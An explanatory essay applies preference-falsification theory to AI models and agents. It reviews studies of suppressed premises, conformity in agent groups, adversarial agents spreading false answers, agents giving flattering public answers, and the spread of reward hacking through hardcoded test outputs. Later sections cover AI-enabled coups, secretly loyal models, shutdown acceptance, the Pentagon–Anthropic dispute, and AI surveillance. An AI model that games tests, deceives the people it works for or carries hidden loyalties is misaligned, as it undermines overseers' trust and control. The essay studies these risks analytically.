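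Ni and Zou looked for the unstated premise at the moment the model began its second answer. They used a technique that estimates, from the model's internal activity, which words it is preparing to produce. Their score was how often the original premise appeared among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, minus how often an unrelated place did. A score near 1 means the premise was almost always in the top 100, and 0 means it appeared there no more often than the unrelated place.

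| Model | Gave in | Premise score after giving in | Gave in with first answer hidden | Premise score with first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Llama gave in most often and showed almost no trace of its original premise, but this does not prove that the others had persuaded it. When Ni and Zou ordered the models to state a different premise, without giving any argument or evidence, the score also fell to almost nothing in three of the four. A low score therefore does not show that the original premise is gone, although a high score does show that it is present. Llama's score rose to 0.25 when the researchers hid its first answer from it, and it reached 0.20 in a freer debate among three copies.

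Qwen3.5-4B's resistance also depended on seeing its first answer. It gave in on 8% of questions when that answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. A ministry that showed its AI system only the majority's view, without the system's earlier objection, might get a very different answer from the same model.

Ni and Zou then artificially strengthened the original premise inside models that had given in. At the most effective strength, Qwen3.5-4B started to give its original answer in 41% of trials, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place instead. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a gap that chance might explain. Strengthening the premise had no effect on Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the strength after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate the method's effect. At least in the smaller Qwen model, the premise seems to have remained usable,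 but it did not change the answer without the researchers' intervention.

The traces were also faint. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten words instead of the top 100, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three. Models that gave in also often showed traces of the premise behind the wrong answer. In the first round of the free debate, counting the answers that the models' internal activity favoured was no more accurate than counting the answers they gave. Ni and Zou write that they use "dissent" to mean a premise the model represents, which is not the same as a belief.

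### Knowing a fact and wanting to reveal it

In Kuran's theory, people lose integrity when they misstate their preferences, and this loss gives them a reason to speak out once it is safe enough. Ukraine's sign-language interpreter, for instance, told the truth without being prompted.

Neither study of AI models found anything that plays this role. A censored Qwen3 model contains facts about Tiananmen Square and can recognise that a statement is false, but it can do both without any wish to correct the falsehood. The model sometimes answered truthfully without special prompting, as we would expect if training had made the true answer less likely without eliminating it. Nothing suggests that it was waiting for a safer moment.

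Suppose China abolished censorship. A journalist who had kept quiet about the massacre for twenty years could publish an article about it that day, and other journalists might follow. A copy of Qwen3 downloaded earlier would keep giving its old answers, because the penalties that shaped them had already ended with its training. Its answers would change only if someone gave it new information, asked in a different way, retrained it or replaced it.

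People remember what they have suppressed, and resentment can build up over the years until a small incident sets it off. A copy of an AI model normally starts each conversation from the same weights, with at most some stored notes about earlier ones, so repeatedly giving a false answer doesn't bring it any closer to giving a true one. But its knowledge doesn't fade through disuse, as Kuran feared people's private knowledge might. Someone who kept the weights could question the model decades later and recover facts that no living official remembered.

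These studies did not test for preferences, so they can't rule them out in other models. A developer could also build in something that works like a preference by training a model to report serious abuses whenever it has a safe way to do so. Researchers could test this by placing evidence of an unlawful order in the model's files, giving it a confidential channel to an inspector, and seeing whether it used the channel unprompted. If it did, a change of circumstances could bring out its objection, as with people. But every copy would have the same disposition, and a government that controlled the weights could train it out of all of them before giving the order.

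## Groups of AI agents and the lone dissenter

Copies of a model in separate institutions rarely receive one another's objections, but AI agents that work together do. An AI agent is a language model set up to act or converse over several steps, and developers increasingly run them in teams. Several researchers have tested how one dissenting agent affects the rest of a group, and whether it can start a chain like the one in Kuran's society of ten people.

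### Sixteen objectors in a group of twenty

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) tried to produce pluralistic ignorance in groups of 20 AI agents. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but each believes the others accept it. YS used 100 scenarios, such as a company ordering its staff back to the office or a neighbourhood association phasing out petrol leaf blowers. In each scenario, 16 agents received a private objection to the policy and four received reasons to support it. The agents first gave their honest opinions in private, then held two rounds of discussion in which each speaker could see everything said so far.

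Next, YS inserted a message from a dissenter who admitted to "serious concerns" and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" Two more rounds followed. YS classified the result as a cascade if open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points.

| Model | Objectors who conformed before the dissent | The same, with two prompts removed | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
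| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

The dissenter set off a cascade in nearly half the scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with any of the other seven models. These figures depend a good deal on the cut-off of 30 points. Averaged over all eight models, 16% of scenarios met it, but 35% would have met a cut-off of 10 points.

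Some of the results don't fit Kuran's account of why people keep quiet. An order from a chief executive silenced no more agents than a casual remark from a few peers, though it should have if the agents were weighing the risk of dissent. News that most of the group agreed with the dissenter should also have been the strongest encouragement to speak, but a vaguer message worked better. YS compared a dissenter who reported an anonymous poll showing 80% opposition with one who had merely spoken to "several people" with the same concerns. The second message raised the cascade rate to 64% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama, compared with 25% and 36% for the poll. Kimi produced no cascades with either.

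The agents misjudged one another, as the theory requires. In YS, 80% of the group opposed the policy, but when asked privately after the discussion, GPT-4o-mini agents estimated 66% on average, GPT-4o agents 49% and Kimi agents 42%. One of the Kimi results must be wrong, because YS also reports that only 0.1% of Kimi agents estimated below half, which is impossible with an average of 42%.

### What an assigned objection can test

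YS wrote the objection into each agent's prompt under the heading "private belief", added that other people seemed to support the policy, and gave the agent the goal of sharing its thoughts while fitting in. The agents therefore did not form the objection themselves, and an agent that kept the objection to itself may just have been following instructions.

YS checked this by removing from the prompts both the statement about other people's support and the goal of fitting in. Conformity fell in seven of the eight models, by 40 points in Llama, but still ranged from 52% to 92%. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction between agents. That goes too far, because the shortened prompts still called the objection private and described who had endorsed the policy. YS had asked for descriptions that would make dissent socially risky. In the leaf-blower scenario, for instance, the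 text said that opponents could look anti-environment. A model could therefore conform because the prompt implies that it should act like a tactful neighbour, even without an instruction to fit in.

The scoring also makes the silence hard to interpret. YS searched each public remark for words such as "oppose" or "reasonable" and counted neutral remarks as conformity. An agent that asked how small landscaping firms would pay for new equipment could therefore count as conforming, although a person might hear a polite objection. When human readers classified a sample of GPT-4o-mini's discussions, they agreed with the keyword method 82% of the time and found more conformity (70% against 58%). So the method did not exaggerate conformity for that model, but YS did not check the other seven. The GPT-4o-mini sample had cascades in 3% of scenarios, compared with 14% in the main run, which suggests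 that the rate for any one model is not very stable.

Another problem is that all 16 objectors ran on the same model and received the same objection. They had different names, but YS deliberately did not vary their personalities. Kuran's chain depends on differences between people, and these agents were nearly identical. Cascades may therefore have been rare as much because of the make-up of the groups as because of the models. Giving some agents a strong objection and others a mild one, or mixing models, would have been a fairer test of whether a chain can form.

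### Answers the agents reached themselves

To find out whether agents hold back dissent, researchers need agents that have reached an answer of their own. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) therefore tested models only on questions they had answered correctly alone. They adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology experiments, in which people said which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group about 32% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the rate fell to 5.5%.

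Soffer and colleagues showed 12 models the answers of seven scripted participants. When all seven were wrong, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When one of the seven was right, they adopted it 14.1% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. The four largest models adopted the wrong answer slightly less often when one participant was right, by at most 3.5 percentage points, while five of the smaller models adopted it more often.

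The small effect of an ally makes sense if the models treat the other answers as evidence, because six votes to one is nearly as strong as seven to none. An ally matters much more to a person who is embarrassed to stand alone. Asking the models to reason before answering worked better than giving them an ally, and halved their conformity to a unanimous majority. All 12 models were fairly small, with downloadable weights. Their scripted companions gave no reasons for their answers, so an ally with a good argument might do better.

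*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Kuran's subject. The researchers put ten models into two-person discussions about a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a manuscript. The roles gave each agent reasons to prefer one side, but nobody told it what to conclude or asked it to agree or fit in. On every turn, the agent answered once off the record and once in public. With no added pressure, the two answers took different sides about 3% of the time. When the researchers gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant, that agent's two answers took different sides about 40% of the time. The rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some off-the-record answers, agents gave career risk as their reason for agreeing in public.

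These results resemble preference falsification more than YS's do. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that an off-the-record answer is just another output for a different audience and doesn't prove what a model believes. A model can write what a nervous junior researcher would confide to a friend without holding any private view. If an agent's public answer moved to match its private one once the pressure ended, the private answer would at least predict the agent's later behavior. The researchers couldn't observe whether this happens because they kept the pressure constant throughout each discussion.

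### Silence and lost answers

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win over a group that is mostly wrong. In their model, an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's gives the majority's answer in public with probability *c*. If it does, it also adopts that answer in private with probability *a*. Agents that voice their own answer may prompt reconsideration, and *γ* measures how strongly this moves agents towards the truth. Starting from a group in which almost everyone is wrong, the correct minority grows if

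(1 − c)γ > ca

The minority grows whenever *c* is below γ / (γ + a). Suppose *γ* is 0.6. If half the agents that keep quiet also change their private answer, the minority grows as long as agents keep quiet less than 55% of the time. If only a tenth of them change it, the limit rises to 86%. If none do, the minority grows at any rate of silence below 100%. In this model, a group can recover even when agents often keep quiet, provided that the quiet agents keep their private answers.

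Mansuri and colleagues then gave teams of agents separate clues to a shared problem, so that each agent's private answer was based on evidence it had seen. In one experiment with four models, they made agents state their private answers. This improved discussion results only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three, including the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal.

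Models that reason before answering voiced disagreement more often but were also more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private. When the researchers switched reasoning off in the same models, the agents kept more of their own answers, and their groups gained more from discussion. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reasoning helped models resist a wrong majority. The results may differ because those models could solve the whole question alone, while each agent here had only some of the clues and had reason to trust the others. The reasoning models also tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and withhold contrary clues, which left their teams without information they needed. On one of the four sets of problems, the model's prediction about withheld dissent did not clearly hold.

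### When the private answer changes first

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found less dissent in AI agents' private answers than in their public ones, although observers usually expect more. Ten agents discussed a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the ten were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer.

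Without an adversary, 0.6% of the agents ended up giving the false answer in private. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Most of the change did not show in the discussion, so the debate would have looked healthy to an inspector reading the transcript. With three adversaries, agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. In most of the other turns with a false private answer, they hedged or talked about something else.

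This is the reverse of preference falsification, because a secret ballot in these groups would have shown more agreement with the false claim than the agents expressed openly. Agents that still gave the right answer in private almost never publicly endorsed the false claim, though they openly rejected it in only 62% of their turns.

The private question asked agents to draw on the discussion as well as their own knowledge, so they might have been reporting the group's view. Huang and colleagues therefore asked again, this time for each agent's own view. The agents kept 86% of their false answers and returned to the truth in 9% of cases.

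Even so, the false answer existed only in the conversation. The model's weights had not changed, and the private question came with a record of the last five rounds. Only 0.2% of answers were false before the discussions began, so a fresh copy with no record of the discussion would very probably answer correctly. Some trace of the right answer may also remain in the model during the conversation, as the traces of abandoned premises in Ni and Zou's experiment suggest, but Huang and colleagues did not look inside the models. Someone would have to notice the problem and start again with a fresh copy to recover the right answer reliably.

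Being in a group did little to protect an agent from a single adversary. An agent alone with the adversary ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% in a group of ten on the same questions, and the difference could be due to chance. Agents that switched to the false answer helped to persuade others. With three adversaries, an agent's chance of switching in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66% when at least five had. This rise may partly reflect questions on which every agent was easy to persuade.

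Higher initial accuracy did not reliably help models resist adversaries either. On one set of questions, two models each answered 85% correctly at the outset. With three adversaries present, one abandoned 25% of its correct answers and the other abandoned 80%. An institution comparing only their initial accuracy would have missed this difference.

An earlier experiment shows why researchers need the private measurement. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is named after a theory that people with minority views keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look larger and silences still more people. The researchers had 100 agents rate a film in turn. When the agents had different personas and could see the average of earlier ratings, whichever side led early became increasingly dominant. When they could see the average but had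 no personas, ratings settled almost at once and hardly moved. Opinions stayed mixed when the agents had personas but couldn't see the average.

This shows that agents with different starting points can converge when they see what others think, but it doesn't show that any of them hid an opinion. Each agent had to give a rating, so none could stay silent, and each gave only one. In the urn experiments on human cascades, researchers knew what each participant had privately drawn, but Zhong and colleagues had no such record of their agents' private views. The agents may have been copying, or they may have found the average persuasive.

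### How cheating spread

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when the dissenting agent is the one behaving badly. Across 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected, but an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

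When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In one set of tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high partly because these agents had been told in one sentence that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

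Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. No submission carried a label. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But on another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

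Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. But the result shows that a model can see others break a rule with official approval and still keep to it. If every agent in a team were a copy of such a model, the team would not need one agent to act honestly before the others followed.

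### Why dissent stalled and cheating did not

Honest warnings also changed what Vaid's agents did, so bad conduct may not be the only behavior that spreads among AI agents. When the cheat in the record had no label, one warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

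After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite the same kind of warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An honest note placed in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference.

| Experiment | What one agent did | How long it kept going | What others gained by following | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YS | Voiced unspecified concerns | One message | Nothing, and their goal was to fit in | Scenarios in which opposition rose by more than 30 points |
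| Huang and colleagues | Asserted a false fact | 16 rounds | Nothing | Agents privately giving the false answer |
| Vaid, networks | Submitted a cheat | Every round | Code that passed the test | Agents that cheated |
| Vaid, chat warnings | Named the faulty test and the rule | One message | Compliance with their instructions | Agents that cheated |

The designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Vaid's cheater gave its teammates working code for a test they could not otherwise pass. Among agents working alone, a snippet of such code raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, even without any sign of approval. YS's dissenter offered no solution, and following it went against the goal in the other agents' prompts. The measures also differ. If cheating in Vaid's networks began near zero, it rose by about 30 points, barely enough to count as a cascade by YS's standard.

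Vaid's warnings may have succeeded because they identified a particular fault and cited a rule that every agent already had in its instructions. YS's dissenter referred to "real problems" without naming one. Officials may well respond similarly, since it is easier to join a colleague who points to the clause an order violates than one who is vaguely uneasy. Nobody has yet tested this with AI agents by giving the same dissenter a specific objection in one group and a vague one in another.

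A fair comparison of how honesty and cheating spread would use the same agents on the same task. One planted agent would either cheat or openly refuse to, sending the same number of messages and receiving the same official response in both cases. If cheating still spread further than refusal when it earned no higher score, that would be good evidence of a real asymmetry between the two.

Vaid did not ask the cheating agents for a private opinion, so we don't know whether any of them objected. Many cited the earlier acceptance as their reason, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. The effect mostly ended with the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated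 39% of the time. As with the false answers in Huang and colleagues' groups, starting again would undo much of the damage, unless the new agents could read the old record.

### One dissenting adviser and a human reader

A dissenting AI may have more effect on people than on other AI agents. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. Participants made their own prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. With five advisers, people who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer this often:

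| Prediction | All five advisers agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, but the drop in the income task could be due to chance. In panels of three, people whose first prediction was right kept it 21% to 42% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% to 75% of the time when one adviser sided with them.

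Tsuchiya and Baba let disagreements among the advisers arise naturally instead of deciding when one would dissent. Disagreements were presumably more common in difficult cases, where people have good reason to trust the majority less. Less conformity also did not always mean better decisions. In the reoffending task, people who had first disagreed with the majority of five advisers ended up right 67% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, but only 37% when one dissented. When the panel split three to two, people became less confident, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

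Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple statistical model, built from a different random sample of the data. GPT-4o only put the tree's reasons into words. The researchers chose trees that were equally accurate overall but disagreed on individual cases. A court that consulted five copies of one language model would see far fewer disagreements.

Participants in this experiment always made their own prediction before seeing any advice, so a dissenting adviser could encourage them to keep that prediction. A judge who read five AI opinions before opening the case file would have no earlier answer to keep.

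## What changes when AI replaces officials and soldiers

A judge who reads the opinions of five AI advisers can still disregard them. If a government gave the judge's whole job to an AI system, only the system could refuse an order given to that post. Rulers have always had to allow for people refusing orders. In Leipzig in 1989, about half the men in some militia companies didn't turn up, and in Ukraine in 2004, officers telephoned the interior troops' commanders to warn them off.

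Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions, and has to earn and keep their loyalty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free rulers from this constraint, because developers could train AI workers to be loyal to one person.

### How many people a ruler must replace

The argument depends on four claims: rulers need the cooperation of many people who might refuse, AI will be able to do those people's work, governments and armies will give it that work, and it will obey one person even when an order is illegal.

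History supports the claim that rulers need cooperation, but they may not need it from many people. Coups succeeded more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, some of them with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. By the same logic, a ruler would not have to replace everyone. Suppose an order takes effect if at least 60% of the relevant posts carry it out. AI that always obeys fills a share *a* of the posts, and a share *r* of the people in the other posts refuse. The share of posts that carry out the order is then

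a + (1 − a)(1 − r)

| People who would refuse | Posts that obedient AI must fill for the order to succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% |

If half the people would refuse an order, it fails in an all-human organisation but succeeds if obedient AI replaces a fifth of the staff. The formula treats all posts as equal, but in Leipzig a few officials held back about 8,000 men. A ruler would gain most by replacing people in positions like theirs.

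In its April 2025 report, Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design and cyber attack, along with robots that can replace soldiers. AI at the time fell well short of this. Officials who draft orders or answer the public's questions are easier to replace than soldiers, because their work doesn't require robots.

Governments have reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI: armies fear falling behind their rivals, ministries want to save money, and leaders want staff who do as they are told. Officers may resist. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted articles in the Chinese military's official newspaper that insist on the human commander's final authority over AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from growing coverage of AI, since the share of AI articles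 that make this point rose only from about 5% to 6%. The newspaper prints what the military authorises, so the articles can't show whether commanders could stop Xi Jinping from handing their work to machines.

The claim about obedience is the most doubtful of the four. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because people will press for military and government systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so can ask for obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to deploy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.

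### Losing leverage without a coup

A population could also lose its influence over the state without anyone planning to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need those citizens to pay taxes, work as soldiers and police, and write and apply the law. A government can't treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. If AI took over this work and companies' AI profits replaced wages as the main source of tax revenue, the government would have less to fear from unhappy citizens.

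Each step might look like an improvement, with less crime, less petty corruption and quicker services. No official would receive an order outrageous enough to refuse, and by the time citizens objected, a strike might do the government little harm.

Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of oil states, whose governments tend to answer less to citizens because they don't need their taxes. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so institutions that are already strong may survive a change in what the state depends on. Elections also give citizens power that doesn't depend on their labour. Hungarians voted Orbán out, though they still needed officials to count the votes honestly and hand over the ministries.

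### Powers a president already has

A head of government may not need new technology to take over. A president already commands the armed forces, courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, and lawsuits and elections take months or years. A president who wants to stay in power can take many small steps, each arguably legal, so that every official is safest doing nothing. Orbán kept his hold on Hungary's courts and media for years with human staff and without sending in troops. If this is how takeovers usually happen, robot armies and secretly loyal AI deserve less attention than the ordinary powers of the executive.

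This is a good account of how rulers gain power, but it barely covers how they lose it. Honecker and Ceaușescu had far more executive power than an elected president, and both fell within weeks once the people under them stopped holding back the crowds. If obedient AI had been guarding the ring road in Leipzig, the number of marchers might not have mattered. A ruler could therefore take over by ordinary means and then use AI to stay in power permanently.

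### Nothing to threaten

A frightened official has a salary, a pension and a family to lose. An AI system has none of these, so threats would not work on it unless it had learned to imitate people who give in to them. Some models give in to social pressure. For example, some agents changed their public answers to please someone offering a grant. Other models resist it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments when its teammates cheated.

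AI that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better check than the people it replaced. Suppose again that an order needs 60% of posts to carry it out, and that only 10% of people are brave enough to refuse. The order succeeds easily with human staff alone, but fails once such AI fills more than a third of the posts.

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents, above all for use in government, that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. These agents would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law on anyone's behalf, unlike "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their employer wanted. The paper also suggests that the law should place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person.

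Forethought recommends a similar rule but points out several difficulties. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may not know enough to judge. Military leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade the army's AI systems to comply. Some preparations for a coup, such as building secret loyalties into an AI system, may not be illegal. A ruler with enough votes can also change the law first. Fidesz abolished the retirement age for constitutional judges through parliament in 2013, so an AI official that followed the law would presumably have applied the change.

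A ruler who controls an AI system's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, which isn't possible with a human judge, though the ruler can dismiss a judge who objects.

Even a refusal that nobody can remove protects less if a ruler can find out in advance what will trigger it. Suppose a would-be dictator gains 100 from a successful coup and loses 200 from a failed one, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If the army is 50% likely to obey and the dictator can't find out beforehand whether it will, he doesn't try. Now suppose the army's AI is also 50% likely to obey, but the dictator can test a copy in private. Half the time, the test shows that the AI will obey, and the coup goes ahead and succeeds.

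Hidden dissent deters rulers partly because they can't measure it. A published rule for an AI system deters them only from giving the orders it covers, and it shows them which orders to reword or split into harmless-looking parts. But a court or parliament could run the same tests on the system as the ruler and demand changes before the army deployed it. It therefore matters a lot who has access to the system beforehand.

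Forethought argues that safeguards are worth having even if a determined leader could remove some of them, because many leaders might seize power only if it were easy. A safeguard that is well established and has few drawbacks is also harder to justify removing. Forethought's report counts contract terms among the safeguards that a government can't change by itself. The Pentagon tried to change some contract terms less than a year after the report came out.

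### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allowed the Pentagon to use them for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree and said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused, and within days the government declared the company a supply chain risk.

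The refusal came from the company's managers, not Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used its models. The terms gave officials a legal reason not to use Claude for mass surveillance, but only a refusal by the model or a report of the breach could have stopped a commander prepared to break the contract.

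The California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August, concluding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The court also noted that shortly before declaring Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply Claude without the limits, under a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security.

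On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a separate designation, made under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supply chain risk exists if anyone may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

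The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

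The dispute suggests that contract terms are a weaker safeguard than Forethought hoped. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude the company and buy from others. A supplier's terms limit a government only while no acceptable competitor will sell without them. A refusal may still cause some delay. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude from its systems, whereas Belarusian state television locked out and replaced its strikers within days.

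The appeals court's concern is still serious. A developer that can train a model to refuse unlawful orders can also train it to obey the developer in secret, and Forethought considers company executives the people most likely to try. The California court found no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its models, but an army can't rely on one company's good character for its security. Forethought recommends buying from several independent suppliers and letting outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. Both measures would make an army less dependent on any one developer without requiring every developer to drop its limits.

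### Refusing an order and accepting shutdown

A developer also has to decide how far a model may resist its users. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

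A model that accepts shutdown can still refuse some orders. It could decline to draft an unlawful detention order, for example, and still let an official switch it off. But the official could then give the task to another model. The strikers at Ukraine's UT-1 stayed in the building, but a model that accepts shutdown can't stay in place once an official decides to switch it off.

There are good reasons not to want AI that can resist shutdown whenever it thinks an order is illegal, since it might be wrong about the law or secretly serving someone else. But if a model accepts shutdown, its refusal to carry out an order protects people only if somebody can hold the official who can shut it down to account. Putting human control first also doesn't settle who should prevail when a minister and a court give opposite instructions.

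### Watching the people who remain

When AI fills only some posts, people in the others can still dissent, but a cascade is less likely. Take the version of Kuran's ten-person society in which opposition reaches 90%. Suppose AI that never objects replaces the person with a threshold of 30, who would join once opposition reached 30%. Opposition then stops at 30%, because the next person joins only at 40%. A ruler who doesn't know who is about to dissent could replace one of the ten at random, and opposition would still reach only 45% on average. In a large organisation with several people at each threshold, a single replacement would be less likely to stop the cascade.

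Governments can also use AI to watch the people who remain, which mainly makes it riskier to be the first to object. A camera or message filter can identify a lone objector at once, whereas police can't easily single out one marcher among 70,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that when bank customers planned to protest in 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the customers' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling.

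Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such systems can't reliably pick out dissidents because dissidents are rare. Suppose a system that is right 99% of the time scans a million people, ten of whom are dissidents. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 other people. The police must either ignore most of the alerts or anger thousands of people who have done nothing. If they raise the threshold for an alert, they will miss real dissidents.

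Their claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic goes too far. A second, equally accurate test with independent errors would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. The argument is also much weaker for the people who serve as checks, because dissent may be common among them. If 100 of 1,000 officers would refuse to fire on a crowd, the same system would flag 99 of them and only nine loyal ones. A ruler could dismiss everyone it flagged and still keep almost all the loyal officers.

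But a system is unlikely to be 99% accurate about views that people deliberately hide. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 officers privately object to firing on civilians, but none has ever disobeyed an order. A model trained on their service records has no refusals to learn from, so it will predict that nearly all would fire. Private messages might reveal more, but officers who know the government reads their messages will be careful about what they write.

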